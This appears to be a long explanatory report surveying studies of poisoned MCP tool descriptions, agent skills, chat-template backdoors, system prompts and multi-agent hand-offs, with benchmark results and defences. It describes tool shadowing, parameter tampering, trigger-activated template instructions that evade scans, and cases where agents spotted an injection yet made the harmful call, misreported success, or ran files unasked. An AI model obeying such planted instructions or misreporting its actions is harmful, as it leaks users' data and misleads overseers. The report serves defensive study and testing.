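OX Security published a larger study, *Plug and Pray*, later in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October. These were MCP servers, skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main stores for JavaScript and Python code. Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers and 26% of the flagged skills.

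Both are shares of flagged items, not of all items. If OX had flagged 100 servers out of 10,000, 22% would mean 22 servers, or 0.22% of the total. The magazine does not give the number of flagged servers or skills, so readers cannot calculate from its article how common poisoned ones are.

The figures are more useful as a description of what OX's flagged components contain. Code that runs on installation or import, a standard sign of a malicious package, appeared in 16% of the flagged MCP servers and none of the flagged skills, but 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions to send data out. A scanner built for packages would look for that kind of code and could pass a skill whose harmful content is written instructions to the agent.

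OX's figure of 82% is harder to interpret because the article does not state what it is a percentage of. The article reports that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version", so no clean version existed for comparison. The preceding sentences concern MCP servers, so the figure probably refers to those, but the base could be flagged servers, confirmed malicious servers or malicious components of all four kinds. It can hardly be all MCP servers, given the other counts. The safest reading is that most of the malicious components in some group OX examined were already malicious when OX first saw them.

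Pinning would not catch such components, so a firm would have to catch them before approving them. Whether a component was malicious when "first observed" also depends on when observation began. If a server turned malicious in June and OX had no earlier copy, a study that began in July would count it as malicious from the start. Components do change later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes skills, investigated by Zenity Labs, that attackers had cloned from existing ones and later modified to steal credentials.

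### What nobody has counted

The proportion of listings that are malicious doesn't measure how widely malicious skills are used. One family of skills in Zenity's investigation had 1.7 million downloads, while many malicious skills may have had almost none. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. However, *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the ClawHub attackers inflated their download numbers, so popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

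All of these counts also cover only components that researchers could download. Liu and colleagues say their collection excludes private repositories, skills that people share directly or deploy inside companies, official collections and MCP servers. None of the studies here sampled a private prompt library or the connectors that a firm writes for its own staff. The closest thing to a count of shared prompts is an earlier survey, cited by Liu and colleagues, of 755,297 custom versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's public store. It found 2,051 that broke the store's policies, through privacy leaks and harmful content among other things, but breaking a content policy is different from carrying a planted instruction.

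Noma Security estimates that a typical company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents, according to Help Net Security's summary of its whitepaper. Noma's researchers assessed hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for what they can do, such as run code or change data. A tool that can delete files counts as high-risk even if its description is honest, so the estimate indicates how much damage a poisoned instruction could do, not how many poisoned instructions exist.

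The rates found in public marketplaces do not apply to private collections. Strangers cannot normally upload to a company's prompt library, so mass campaigns like the one on ClawHub should be rare there. But no outside researcher scans the library, so the company would have to do its own count.

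## Experiments with poisoned connector descriptions

Marketplace counts give some idea of how many poisoned components exist. To test what happens when an assistant loads one, researchers write poisoned tool descriptions, connect them to an AI application, make an ordinary request and record what the model does. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark for such tests, and later studies regularly cite its figures.

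### How MCPTox works

The researchers started with 45 real MCP servers offering 353 tools. For each server, they created fake tools with poisoned descriptions. Each test case pairs a poisoned tool with a harmless request. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 drafted the cases, and the researchers checked by hand that a genuine tool on the same server could carry out each harmful action. They report 1,348 cases, but their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

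To run a case, the tester puts the poisoned description into the system prompt alongside the server's genuine tools and sends the harmless request. The tester then records the tool call the model generates, including parameters such as an email's recipient. The benchmark scores only this generated call, so a success does not prove that any data left a computer.

The office assistant from the first section can illustrate the three types of attack:

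- The employee asks for an exchange rate, which is what a fake currency converter offers. Its description leads the model to open a private file with a genuine file tool instead.
- The employee asks the assistant to save a document. A fake tool that nobody asked for, posing as a background security check, has a description that sets a rule for all file operations, and the model opens the private file because of that rule.
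- The employee asks the assistant to send an email. The model calls the right mail tool, but a rule in another tool's description makes it change the recipient.

Wang and colleagues call the first two function hijacking, with an explicit and an implicit trigger, and the third parameter tampering.

The benchmark sorts the results into four outcomes. In a "success", the model uses a genuine tool to carry out the planted instruction. "Ignored" means that the model does only what the user asked, and "refused" means that it recognizes the instruction as suspicious and declines. In "direct execution", the model calls the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack because such a call is easier to notice, but an operator would still consider it a problem. Direct execution made up 18.9% of failures. In some of those calls, the model may have been trying to do what the user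 asked, since in the first type of attack the user wants what the fake tool offers.

### Results for models from 2025 and earlier

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering). The average attack success rate across these 20 settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest, 5.1%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are poor estimates for an assistant built today.

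Altering a parameter worked better than hijacking a call. It succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. On o1-mini with the basic attack text, it succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 43.6% and 56.7% for the two hijacking attacks. The researchers suggest that a model finds the change harder to detect because the call still matches the user's request. A tester could miss it for the same reason. If the log records only tool names, a diverted email looks the same as the one the employee wanted, so the test has to compare the recipient too.

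Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted instruction, which is weaker protection than recognising it as an attack.

The researchers also added two stock phrases that attackers use to make an instruction seem urgent or overriding. These raised the average success rate by only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points, but their effects on Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed widely. One phrase cut the success rate for altered parameters from 47.7% to 6.4%, while the other raised it to 53.7%. A tester who had used only the first phrase would have thought the model much safer than it was.

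### Attacks written for tool outputs failed in descriptions

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues took the attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in the results that tools return. They moved these texts into tool descriptions and tried them on Qwen3-8b.

| Attack text placed in the tool description | Qwen3-8b with reasoning | Qwen3-8b without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
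| Written for descriptions (MCPTox) | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| Written for tool outputs (InjecAgent) | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A tester who had reused the older attacks would have concluded that this model was safe from poisoned descriptions.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. A tool's output is usually the newest text in the model's input, whereas a description is one of many that the application loaded earlier. The InjecAgent texts also contain only a harmful action, with no condition or reason for performing it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only one fairly small model, and the researchers do not report how often the InjecAgent texts succeeded against that model in their original position, so the texts may have been weak against it in either position.

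*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* reports further differences between channels, based on tests of poisoned descriptions and error messages on ten combinations of client application and model. With GPT-4o in the code editor Cursor, a poisoned description never extracted the system prompt, tool list or chat history, but a poisoned error message did so every time. When the goal was to misuse a tool from another connector, the description worked in 60% of runs and the error message in none. Averaged over all combinations and goals, descriptions succeeded about 75% of the time and error messages 88%. Each figure for a single combination rests on five runs, which the researchers intended to show that the attacks were possible, not to estimate how often they work.

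Test results for one channel are therefore weak evidence about another. An operator needs attack texts written for connector descriptions, and cannot rely instead on a model developer's published figures, which cover instructions hidden in web pages or documents.

### How one tool's description affects another tool

Testing each connector separately can miss an attack that needs two of them. In *A First Look*, the researchers gave a tool for adding numbers a description that named the attacker's address as the recipient for emails sent with another server's mail tool. When the user asked to send an email, the model filled in that address. This attack, which the researchers call tool shadowing, worked in most combinations of model and client in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, always without a call to the adding tool. A review of the mail connector's code and description would find nothing wrong.

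*MCP Tools*, an article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease of the security vendor Elastic, demonstrates an attack through a tool's parameters. A tool for tidying up code had a parameter for the context of the conversation, and GitHub Copilot filled it with part of its system prompt, a list of its tools and details of the user's computer. The researchers warn that a suggestive parameter name may be enough, even without any instruction in the description. A reviewer who reads only the main description would miss such an attack.

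In *A First Look*, when two tools had the same name, Cursor called whichever came first in its list, even when the model had chosen the other one. The model made the right choice and the client overrode it, so a test that checked only the model's output would have reported a pass.

For these reasons, an operator should test a connector together with the others its users have installed. Adding a new connector is also a reason to retest the old ones, even if they haven't changed.

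### What client applications check and show

A client application could check a description before the model receives it, or show users enough detail to notice a bad tool call. In November 2025, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* tested four poisoned tools on seven clients. It rated a result safe if the client or model prevented the attack, partial if the attack met warnings or limits, and unsafe if the attack finished undetected.

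| Client | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a deceptive link | Running a downloaded script | Can the user see the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | Partly |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Mostly |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | Partly |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partly |
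| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partly |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | Hardly |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Hardly |

Five of the seven clients loaded descriptions without checking them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partially. Many of the safe results in the table therefore had other causes. The researchers attribute the three safe results on private files to the model's own refusals. Gemini CLI and Claude Code avoided the deceptive link because they run in a text terminal, where the attack could not produce a clickable link.

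The data are too limited to support the researchers' claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Cursor, which did worst, ran several models under its default setting, while most of the other clients ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers report no repeated runs. Cursor and Cline also ran the downloaded script only "when explicitly instructed", so those two results may not measure what a description can do by itself. All seven clients may have changed since the tests.

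*A First Look* allows a fairer comparison because it includes the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in four clients. In all four, poisoned descriptions succeeded every time at misusing the client's built-in tools and at extracting the contents of the request. Success at misusing tools from other connectors ranged from 20% in Claude Desktop to 80% in Cline. These rates represent one and four successes in five runs, so they are only slight evidence that the client made a difference.

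The clients in that study differed more clearly in what they displayed. All except Cline hid the details of a tool call by default, so a user whose email had gone to an attacker would see only a message that it had been sent. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked a suspicious call and displayed a message about its usage policy, but at other times it displayed the message and made the call anyway. A tester should therefore check what reached the mail server, regardless of what the client displays.

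Asking users to approve each call helps only if they can see the important part of the call. In the seven-client study, Claude Desktop and Cline listed every parameter in their approval windows, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. Beretta and colleagues add that clients do not always prompt the user for approval when the model uses a built-in tool.

### Agent frameworks do not fill the gap

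Companies that build their own assistants often use an agent framework, a software library that connects a model to its tools. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested eleven frameworks, plus direct use of OpenAI's programming interface, with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. The researchers work for Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. They ran nearly every combination once in July 2026 and then repeated the whole set. The verdicts matched in 93.5% of cases.

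Each test gave the agent five genuine tools, a malicious server and a folder containing a fake secret. A decoy server recorded any data the agent sent out. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid tests, or 22.9%. Twenty-six scenarios used the main tool description, and the rest used other channels, such as tool results and memory.

None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the twelve set-ups, and the lowest rates were unintended effects of the frameworks' designs. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that copied a genuine tool's name. AG2, at 4.6%, rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for its low rate, because the model still generated the harmful call and a different way of connecting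 the tools would let it through.

Although the averages are similar, the success rate with Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine set-ups, while with DeepSeek-R1 it did not vary. An operator therefore cannot assume that a framework's average applies to its own combination of framework and model.

The Dynatrace researchers sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass descriptions on exactly as it receives them. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already need to control the server, and that it tells developers using its AutoGen framework to connect only to servers they trust. The maintainers of MCP's software kit expect the client application to review tool calls. Each answer is defensible, but together they leave the checking to whoever deploys the assistant.

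### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Their evidence that reasoning increases susceptibility is fairly strong. Turning on reasoning mode raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, by 22 to 35 percentage points.

The evidence that larger models are more susceptible is weaker. With reasoning on, the rates for the Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%. The researchers compared the 8b and 32b models, which do show an increase. But the 14b model was less susceptible than the 8b, and the largest model was less susceptible than the 32b. The rates rise and fall in the same order without reasoning.

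Shaikh and Montaruli provide figures for newer models, and these contradict any general rule:

| Model | Successful attacks / valid tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
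| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 was twice as susceptible as its predecessor and also more susceptible than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B, at 34.3%. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much each developer invests in safety training. That fits the pattern, but they did not measure the training. They also suggest that models may become easier to poison as they get better at following instructions, although their results for Claude suggest the opposite.

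Refusals have become more common too. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, whereas every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time. But in four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. *A First Look* had already reported similar behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that searches a model's reply for a warning would count these failures as passes.

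A low attack success rate can also have causes other than the model's good judgement. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's later tests. Those tests used different attacks and required the agent to work through a real framework, which DeepSeek-R1 may have been bad at. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so their data cannot show whether this explains the low rate. An operator can check for this by running each request once with a clean description and seeing whether the assistant completes the task.

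The two studies also define success differently. In about half of the 2026 study's successful attacks (1,067 of 2,113), the agent sent the decoy address to one of the malicious server's own tools. MCPTox requires the model to misuse a genuine tool, so it would probably have counted many of these as failures. The decoy server confirmed that the agent had sent out the fake secret in only 255 cases. The drop from MCPTox's 36.5% average to the 2026 study's 22.9% therefore does not measure how much models improved between the studies.

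Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, found that whether a warning works also depends on the model. Han gave a malicious tool a label with an instruction to inspect the code before using it, while a poisoned memory contained the claim that the user had already approved the tool. The label could override the memory in a GLM model, but not in models from DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The 2026 figures also have gaps. Shaikh and Montaruli tested only one Google model, the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, so they have no result for Gemini. Eight of the 18 model names they used were not tied to a fixed version, so the provider could change the model behind the name. Most of their scenarios came from published attacks, which developers may have included in training. Claude Fable 5's 0.4% is good evidence that it resists those attacks, but testers would need to write new ones to see how it handles unfamiliar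 attacks.

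## Experiments with poisoned templates and system prompts

A poisoned tool description is in the model's input from the first request, so anyone who logs the input can read it. But a chat template can keep a planted instruction out of the input until a certain phrase appears. Until then, the template is dormant and behaves like a clean one.

### How a chat template can hold back an instruction

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues tested poisoned templates on 18 open-weight models in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, first posted in February 2026. They work for the security vendor Pillar Security and for Fujitsu Research.

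Many people who run open-weight models download them as GGUF files, each of which contains a compressed model and its chat template. Model developers usually publish full-size versions and leave volunteers to make the compressed ones. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files. An attacker can download one, edit its template and upload it again without changing the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or having access to the victim's computers.

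The template runs before any of the user's text reaches the model, and the poisoned version works in four steps:

1. The application hands the conversation to the template.
2. The template searches the latest message for the trigger phrase.
3. If the phrase is missing, the template produces exactly the same input as the original would.
4. If the phrase is there, the template puts the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt.

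Let T(m) be the input that the clean template makes from a conversation m, and let p be the planted instruction. The poisoned template also produces T(m) when the trigger is absent, but it produces p followed by T(m) when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text from both templates, so no test of its answers can tell them apart.

The edit takes fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds of lines. The researchers chose triggers that people type anyway, such as a request for a precise answer, so the victim sets off the attack without the attacker doing anything more.

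### Accuracy with and without the trigger

The researchers ran each model under four conditions, combining a clean or poisoned template with a request that did or did not contain the trigger. Each condition used 500 factual questions. The planted instruction told the model to give believable wrong answers. Three of the models had these accuracy rates:

| Template and request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
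|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no trigger | 96.0% | 92.2% | 85.8% |
| Clean, with trigger | 95.0% | 94.6% | 88.6% |
| Poisoned, no trigger | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% |
| Poisoned, with trigger | 7.2% | 9.8% | 2.6% |

Across 18 models from seven families, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger activated the poisoned template. The wrong answers were fluent. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

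In the conditions without an active attack, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, which the researchers describe as no measurable loss. The largest change was 6 points, for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The planted instruction cannot have caused these changes, because it never reached the models in those conditions.

In another experiment, the instruction told models to include a link chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, they included a visible link 90% of the time on average, a link hidden in the page's code 81% of the time and an encoded link 67% of the time. Without the trigger, no model included the link. Fogel and colleagues summarise these results as success rates above 80%, which is true only of the visible and hidden links.

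The researchers repeated both experiments with three models on four inference engines (programs that load and run model files): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed little, because all four engines execute the template before running the model. Switching engines would therefore not protect a firm that had downloaded a poisoned file.

### Agents that misbehave only on cue

The researchers also tested agents on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, because a wrong bank transfer is more serious than a wrong answer. They report 3,868 episodes, although the sample sizes in their detailed results add up to more. AgentDojo gives an agent tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel, then checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Agent Security Bench gives the agent several legitimate tools and one that serves the attacker, and the planted instruction told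 the agent to prefer the attacker's tool.

| Model with poisoned template | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | At most 0.8% | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.8% | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | At most 0.8% | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

The AgentDojo contrast is strong evidence of dormancy. The other benchmark supports the researchers' claim of reliable control more strongly for Mistral than for the other two models. GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 15% of runs without any planted instruction in its input, and most of the triggered attacks on Qwen3 8B failed.

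Qwen3's low attack success rate on AgentDojo does not show that it recognised the attack. In about 46% of the failed attacks, the model's reasoning dealt only with the user's task. In another 28%, it ran out of room to finish reasoning, and in 15% it miscopied the attacker's account number. It rarely refused. The other two models also received a more complete version of the instruction, so the three rates do not rank the models fairly.

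The researchers then demonstrated the attack on browser-use, a popular open-source agent that operates websites, using wording found on ordinary checkout pages as the trigger. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent a fictional customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials where the agent only researched products, it sent nothing, so a tester who never let it reach a checkout page would have missed the attack.

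### Why input filters and platform scans missed the instruction

A filter on user input checks a message before the template runs, when the message contains only the trigger, an ordinary phrase with nothing harmful in it. The template then adds the attacker's instruction where the operator's instructions normally go.

AgentDojo's own defence marks text from emails, web pages and other outside sources so that the model treats it with caution. This defence made no measurable difference, because the planted instruction did not come from those sources. Of the three defences in Agent Security Bench, two barely affected the attack success rate on Mistral. The third, which adds an instruction against injection, cut the rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent stopped completing legitimate tasks. An operator could log the input after the template has run, but the log would contain the planted instruction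 only for requests that included the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and kept a screenshot of one completed security scan, which raised no flag. The platform's scanners check for malware, unsafe ways of loading data and known weaknesses in model files and programs. A chat template is plain text, and it can normally contain a rule that adds words when a phrase appears. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study of the same kind of attack, also found that Hugging Face's checks missed its malicious template. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the scans had a gap when tested, though the platform may have changed them since.

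Hugging Face told the researchers in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an app for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. As with the agent frameworks, this leaves whoever deploys the model to check it. They can at least find the planted lines while they are dormant, for example by comparing the template with the publisher's copy.

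### System prompts that mislead on every request

A system prompt is usually plain text without code, so anything an attacker adds to it is in the model's input every time.

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) assumed that an attacker could already edit the system prompt, perhaps through a flaw in a software library, or had distributed an application containing a poisoned one. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were judging the emotion of a sentence, identifying spam, finding flaws in code, solving logic questions and comparing decimal numbers.

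The simplest attack, a direct instruction to bias the results, was highly effective on every model and task. Incorrect worked examples mainly affected requests that resembled them, but they affected a wider range of requests when the application kept a conversation history and the attacker had sent a few prepared messages at the start. Guo and Cai treat the versions with and without a history as two strategies.

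The fourth strategy used examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. One set compared the digits after the decimal point as if they were whole numbers. This method correctly ranks 9.8 above 9.7 but wrongly ranks 7.18 above 7.8. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have approved the examples. In the number task, asking DeepSeek-V3 to work step by step did not correct the error; the user had to spell out the correct steps.

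Guo and Cai grade each attack as highly, partly or not effective and give no success percentages, so their results show that the attacks can work but not how often. They also conclude that reasoning models resist faulty examples better than other models. That comparison is doubtful because they count GPT-4o as a reasoning model and suggest that the smaller DeepSeek-R1 resisted partly because it could not follow the examples.

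Their formal definition is too broad for a tester to use. It counts a changed prompt as poisoned if the model's output differs for every request in some set, even if that set contains only one request. A prompt in which an operator corrected a shop's opening hours would therefore count as poisoned.

Testers can fairly easily catch an instruction that biases every result by asking questions whose answers they know. So an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has reason to limit the harm to a few subjects.

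### A useful prompt that misleads on chosen questions

*PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) models an attacker who uploads a helpful-looking prompt, such as one for a history tutor, to a public library. People who download it get reasonable answers to most questions but wrong answers to the ones the attacker chose.

The researchers searched for such prompts automatically, using 10 phrasings of the chosen question and 20 ordinary questions for each target. They then tested each resulting prompt on 100 new phrasings and 1,000 new ordinary questions. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer. A perfect match scores 100. The table compares the poisoned prompt with a hand-written one.

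| Model | Chosen questions: hand-written → poisoned | Ordinary questions: hand-written → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.0 → 33.4 | 73.1 → 63.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 → 32.7 | 85.0 → 66.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 → 28.2 | 52.1 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5 → 34.9 | 56.7 → 50.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3 → 52.4 | 68.2 → 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 → 69.5 | 69.2 → 61.0 |

The poisoned prompts did far more damage on the chosen questions, but they also lowered scores on ordinary questions by 6 to 18 points in five of the six models. Pham and Le describe this loss as minimal, which is hard to accept for Llama 2 13B. Using more ordinary questions in the search did not remove the loss, and they suggest that changing what a model says about one subject also affects its answers on related ones.

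A tester can detect this leakage. A chat template can switch the planted text off completely, whereas a poisoned system prompt is always present and relies on the model to apply it selectively. But to notice the loss, the tester needs a score from another prompt for comparison. Without one, someone who has just downloaded a history tutor may conclude that the model is mediocre at history.

In another experiment, the attacker wanted a particular false answer rather than any wrong one. The researchers used questions about politics, health, conspiracy theories and other subjects prone to misconceptions. They built the prompts with two-choice questions and tested them on questions with free-form answers. Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.2 for agreement with the attacker's answers when given the prompt found by the search and 58.6 when given a hand-written one, so the search added little. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored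 84.0 and GPT-4o-mini 52.5.

The researchers tested the two OpenAI models on only ten target questions each, citing their budget. They also tested only single questions, not longer conversations, and did not check whether people reading the prompts would notice anything wrong.

### Template code and settings that act only together

A planted condition can also be split across files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) studied the wrapper (the code that builds a model's prompts and formats its answers) and the configuration file it reads. In the main test, the wrapper acted only if it contained a certain marker and matched values in the configuration file. Neither file had any effect alone, so a reviewer who examined them separately could approve both.

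This wrapper changed the model's answer after the model wrote it, unlike a poisoned chat template. The researchers used harmless changes, mainly a visible banner. They tested 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the condition worked as designed every time. On the five models in the main evaluation, the change was visible or took effect in 91% to 100% of outputs. With various defences in place, the rate was still 68% to 82%.

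The attack requires both a tampered download and a secret value, which somebody has to supply on the computer where the wrapper runs. Arif and colleagues assume that the person activating the attack can do this, but an attacker with that much access might have simpler options. Their work is better evidence of a gap in file review than of a likely attack. Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and configuration file, blocks the attack, but signing only the model's weights does not.

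Most ordinary benchmark scores changed little even when the attack was active, because the scoring software picked out the label or number it needed and ignored the banner. Accuracy went from 84.3% to 86.0% in sorting news articles and from 91.3% to 90.8% in judging the tone of film reviews. Only the image-caption score fell noticeably, from 100 to 89.3, because that test compared the full text of each caption with the clean version.

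### What a passed quality test can miss

Quality tests usually measure whether a system still does its job, so a poisoned template passes them while it is dormant. In experiments by Fogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B scored exactly the same with a poisoned template as with a clean one on 500 questions that did not contain the trigger.

However, the attacker needs a trigger that real users will supply, so a tester may hit it by accident. If one request in a thousand contains the trigger phrase, a service that handles 10,000 requests a day will receive it about ten times a day, while a test of 500 requests will more likely than not miss it. Requests taken from real use are better test inputs than a standard benchmark, whose questions may never contain the phrases that customers use.

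A test can trigger the attack and still miss it if it measures the wrong thing. The browser agent completed its purchases correctly, so a test of task completion would have recorded four successes. The stolen card details appeared only in the agent's network traffic log.

### How far the results apply to hosted frontier models

When a firm uses a hosted model through the developer's API, the developer assembles the final input on its own servers, so the firm does not download a chat template. The attack that Fogel and colleagues tested therefore mainly threatens firms that run downloaded models or buy access from someone who does. A hosted model can still receive a poisoned system prompt if the operator took the prompt from a library or failed to notice that it had been changed.

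Whether a frontier model would obey that prompt is harder to say. Within three of the families in the chat-template study, larger models followed the instruction to give wrong answers more closely, as their accuracy under attack shows:

| Family | Accuracy with the trigger, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 19.2%; 3B: 10.2%; 8B: 7.2%; 70B: 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 17.2%; 7B: 9.8%; 72B: 2.0% |
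| Gemma 2 | 2B: 11.0%; 9B: 5.2%; 27B: 4.6% |
| Qwen3 | 4B: 67.6%; 8B: 29.6% |

Pham and Le's attack worked on Qwen2.5 models of every size they tested, from 3B to 32B. The larger models kept more of their accuracy on ordinary questions, which would make the poisoning harder to notice.

Factors other than size also matter. The Qwen3 models resisted the instruction to give wrong answers much better than Qwen2.5 models of similar size, yet both inserted the attacker's visible link every time. A model may resist an instruction to deceive the user and still follow a planted instruction that looks harmless.

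Frontier models' resistance to poisoned tool descriptions, which succeeded against Claude Fable 5 only 0.4% of the time, may not carry over to poisoned system prompts either. Developers train models to treat the system prompt as authoritative, and a planted request to recommend a certain supplier looks much like a genuine one from the operator. A frontier model might refuse an instruction to lie about facts, but it has little basis for refusing an instruction that an honest operator could have written.

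There is little direct evidence on hosted models, and most of it is old. It consists largely of results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that were not graded by percentage, and ten-question trials of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. *BadTemplate* includes three closed-source models, but it dates from February 2026 and predates the current leading models. The GPT-5.4-mini result from Arif and colleagues doesn't measure obedience, because the wrapper altered the answer without the model's involvement. For the same reason, that attack should also work with a newer model, as long as the firm runs the tampered wrapper. It is still unknown how today's leading hosted models respond to a poisoned system prompt. An operator can test its own model by planting a harmless instruction with a known trigger.

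## Experiments on orchestrators, memory and hand-offs between agents

A poisoned template or system prompt stays in one file, where a reviewer can find it. In the orchestration layer, however, the orchestrator orders and labels text, summarises it into memory and passes it between agents as instructions. Any of these steps can give the text more authority than it had when it arrived.

### One sentence, from a support ticket to the mail agent

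Suppose the office assistant has two agents. The reading agent can open support tickets through a connector but cannot send anything. The mail agent can open the contracts folder and send email. A supplier's ticket contains a false claim that the employee wants copies of new contracts sent to an outside address.

| Step | Form of the claim | Likely label | Apparent author |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connector returns the ticket | Original wording, among other text | Tool output | The supplier |
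| The reading agent summarises the ticket | One point in a list | Assistant | The firm's own agent |
| The orchestrator saves a note to memory | A preference about contracts | Memory | The employee |
| A new session starts and loads the note | The same preference, next to the request | System or user | The operator or the employee |
| The orchestrator gives the mail agent a contract to send | A detail of the task | User | The orchestrator |

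The mail agent gets a normal-looking task from the orchestrator but not the ticket itself, and it has the permissions that the reading agent lacked. A filter on tool outputs could catch the claim in the first step but not later, when it no longer arrives as a tool output.

### False error reports in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks. They targeted the status reports that an orchestrator uses to decide what to do next by planting false error messages in files and web pages. An agent that opened one of these files or pages passed the error on as if it were genuine. The orchestrator then often told another agent to run the attacker's program to get around the problem.

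To measure success safely, the researchers changed the code-running agent to write a unique string to a file instead of running the program. They tried each combination of framework, model, request and error message ten times.

In the main web-page test, success rates ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini in an AutoGen set-up where agents take turns in a fixed order. The paper reports averages of 45% to 64% for the five set-ups, but some of these do not match its results for individual models. The four rates for the fixed-order set-up average 76.5%, not the reported 58%, so the individual model rates are safer to use.

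Testing GPT-4o alone would have made it look safe, because it never ran malicious code when the researchers asked it to directly. In the web-page test, it ran such code 58% to 90% of the time, depending on the set-up.

The logs also record failures that a narrower test would have missed. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the agent to run the program. In one AutoGen run, the system finished describing a harmless file, then explored the folder without being asked and ran a malicious file it found there.

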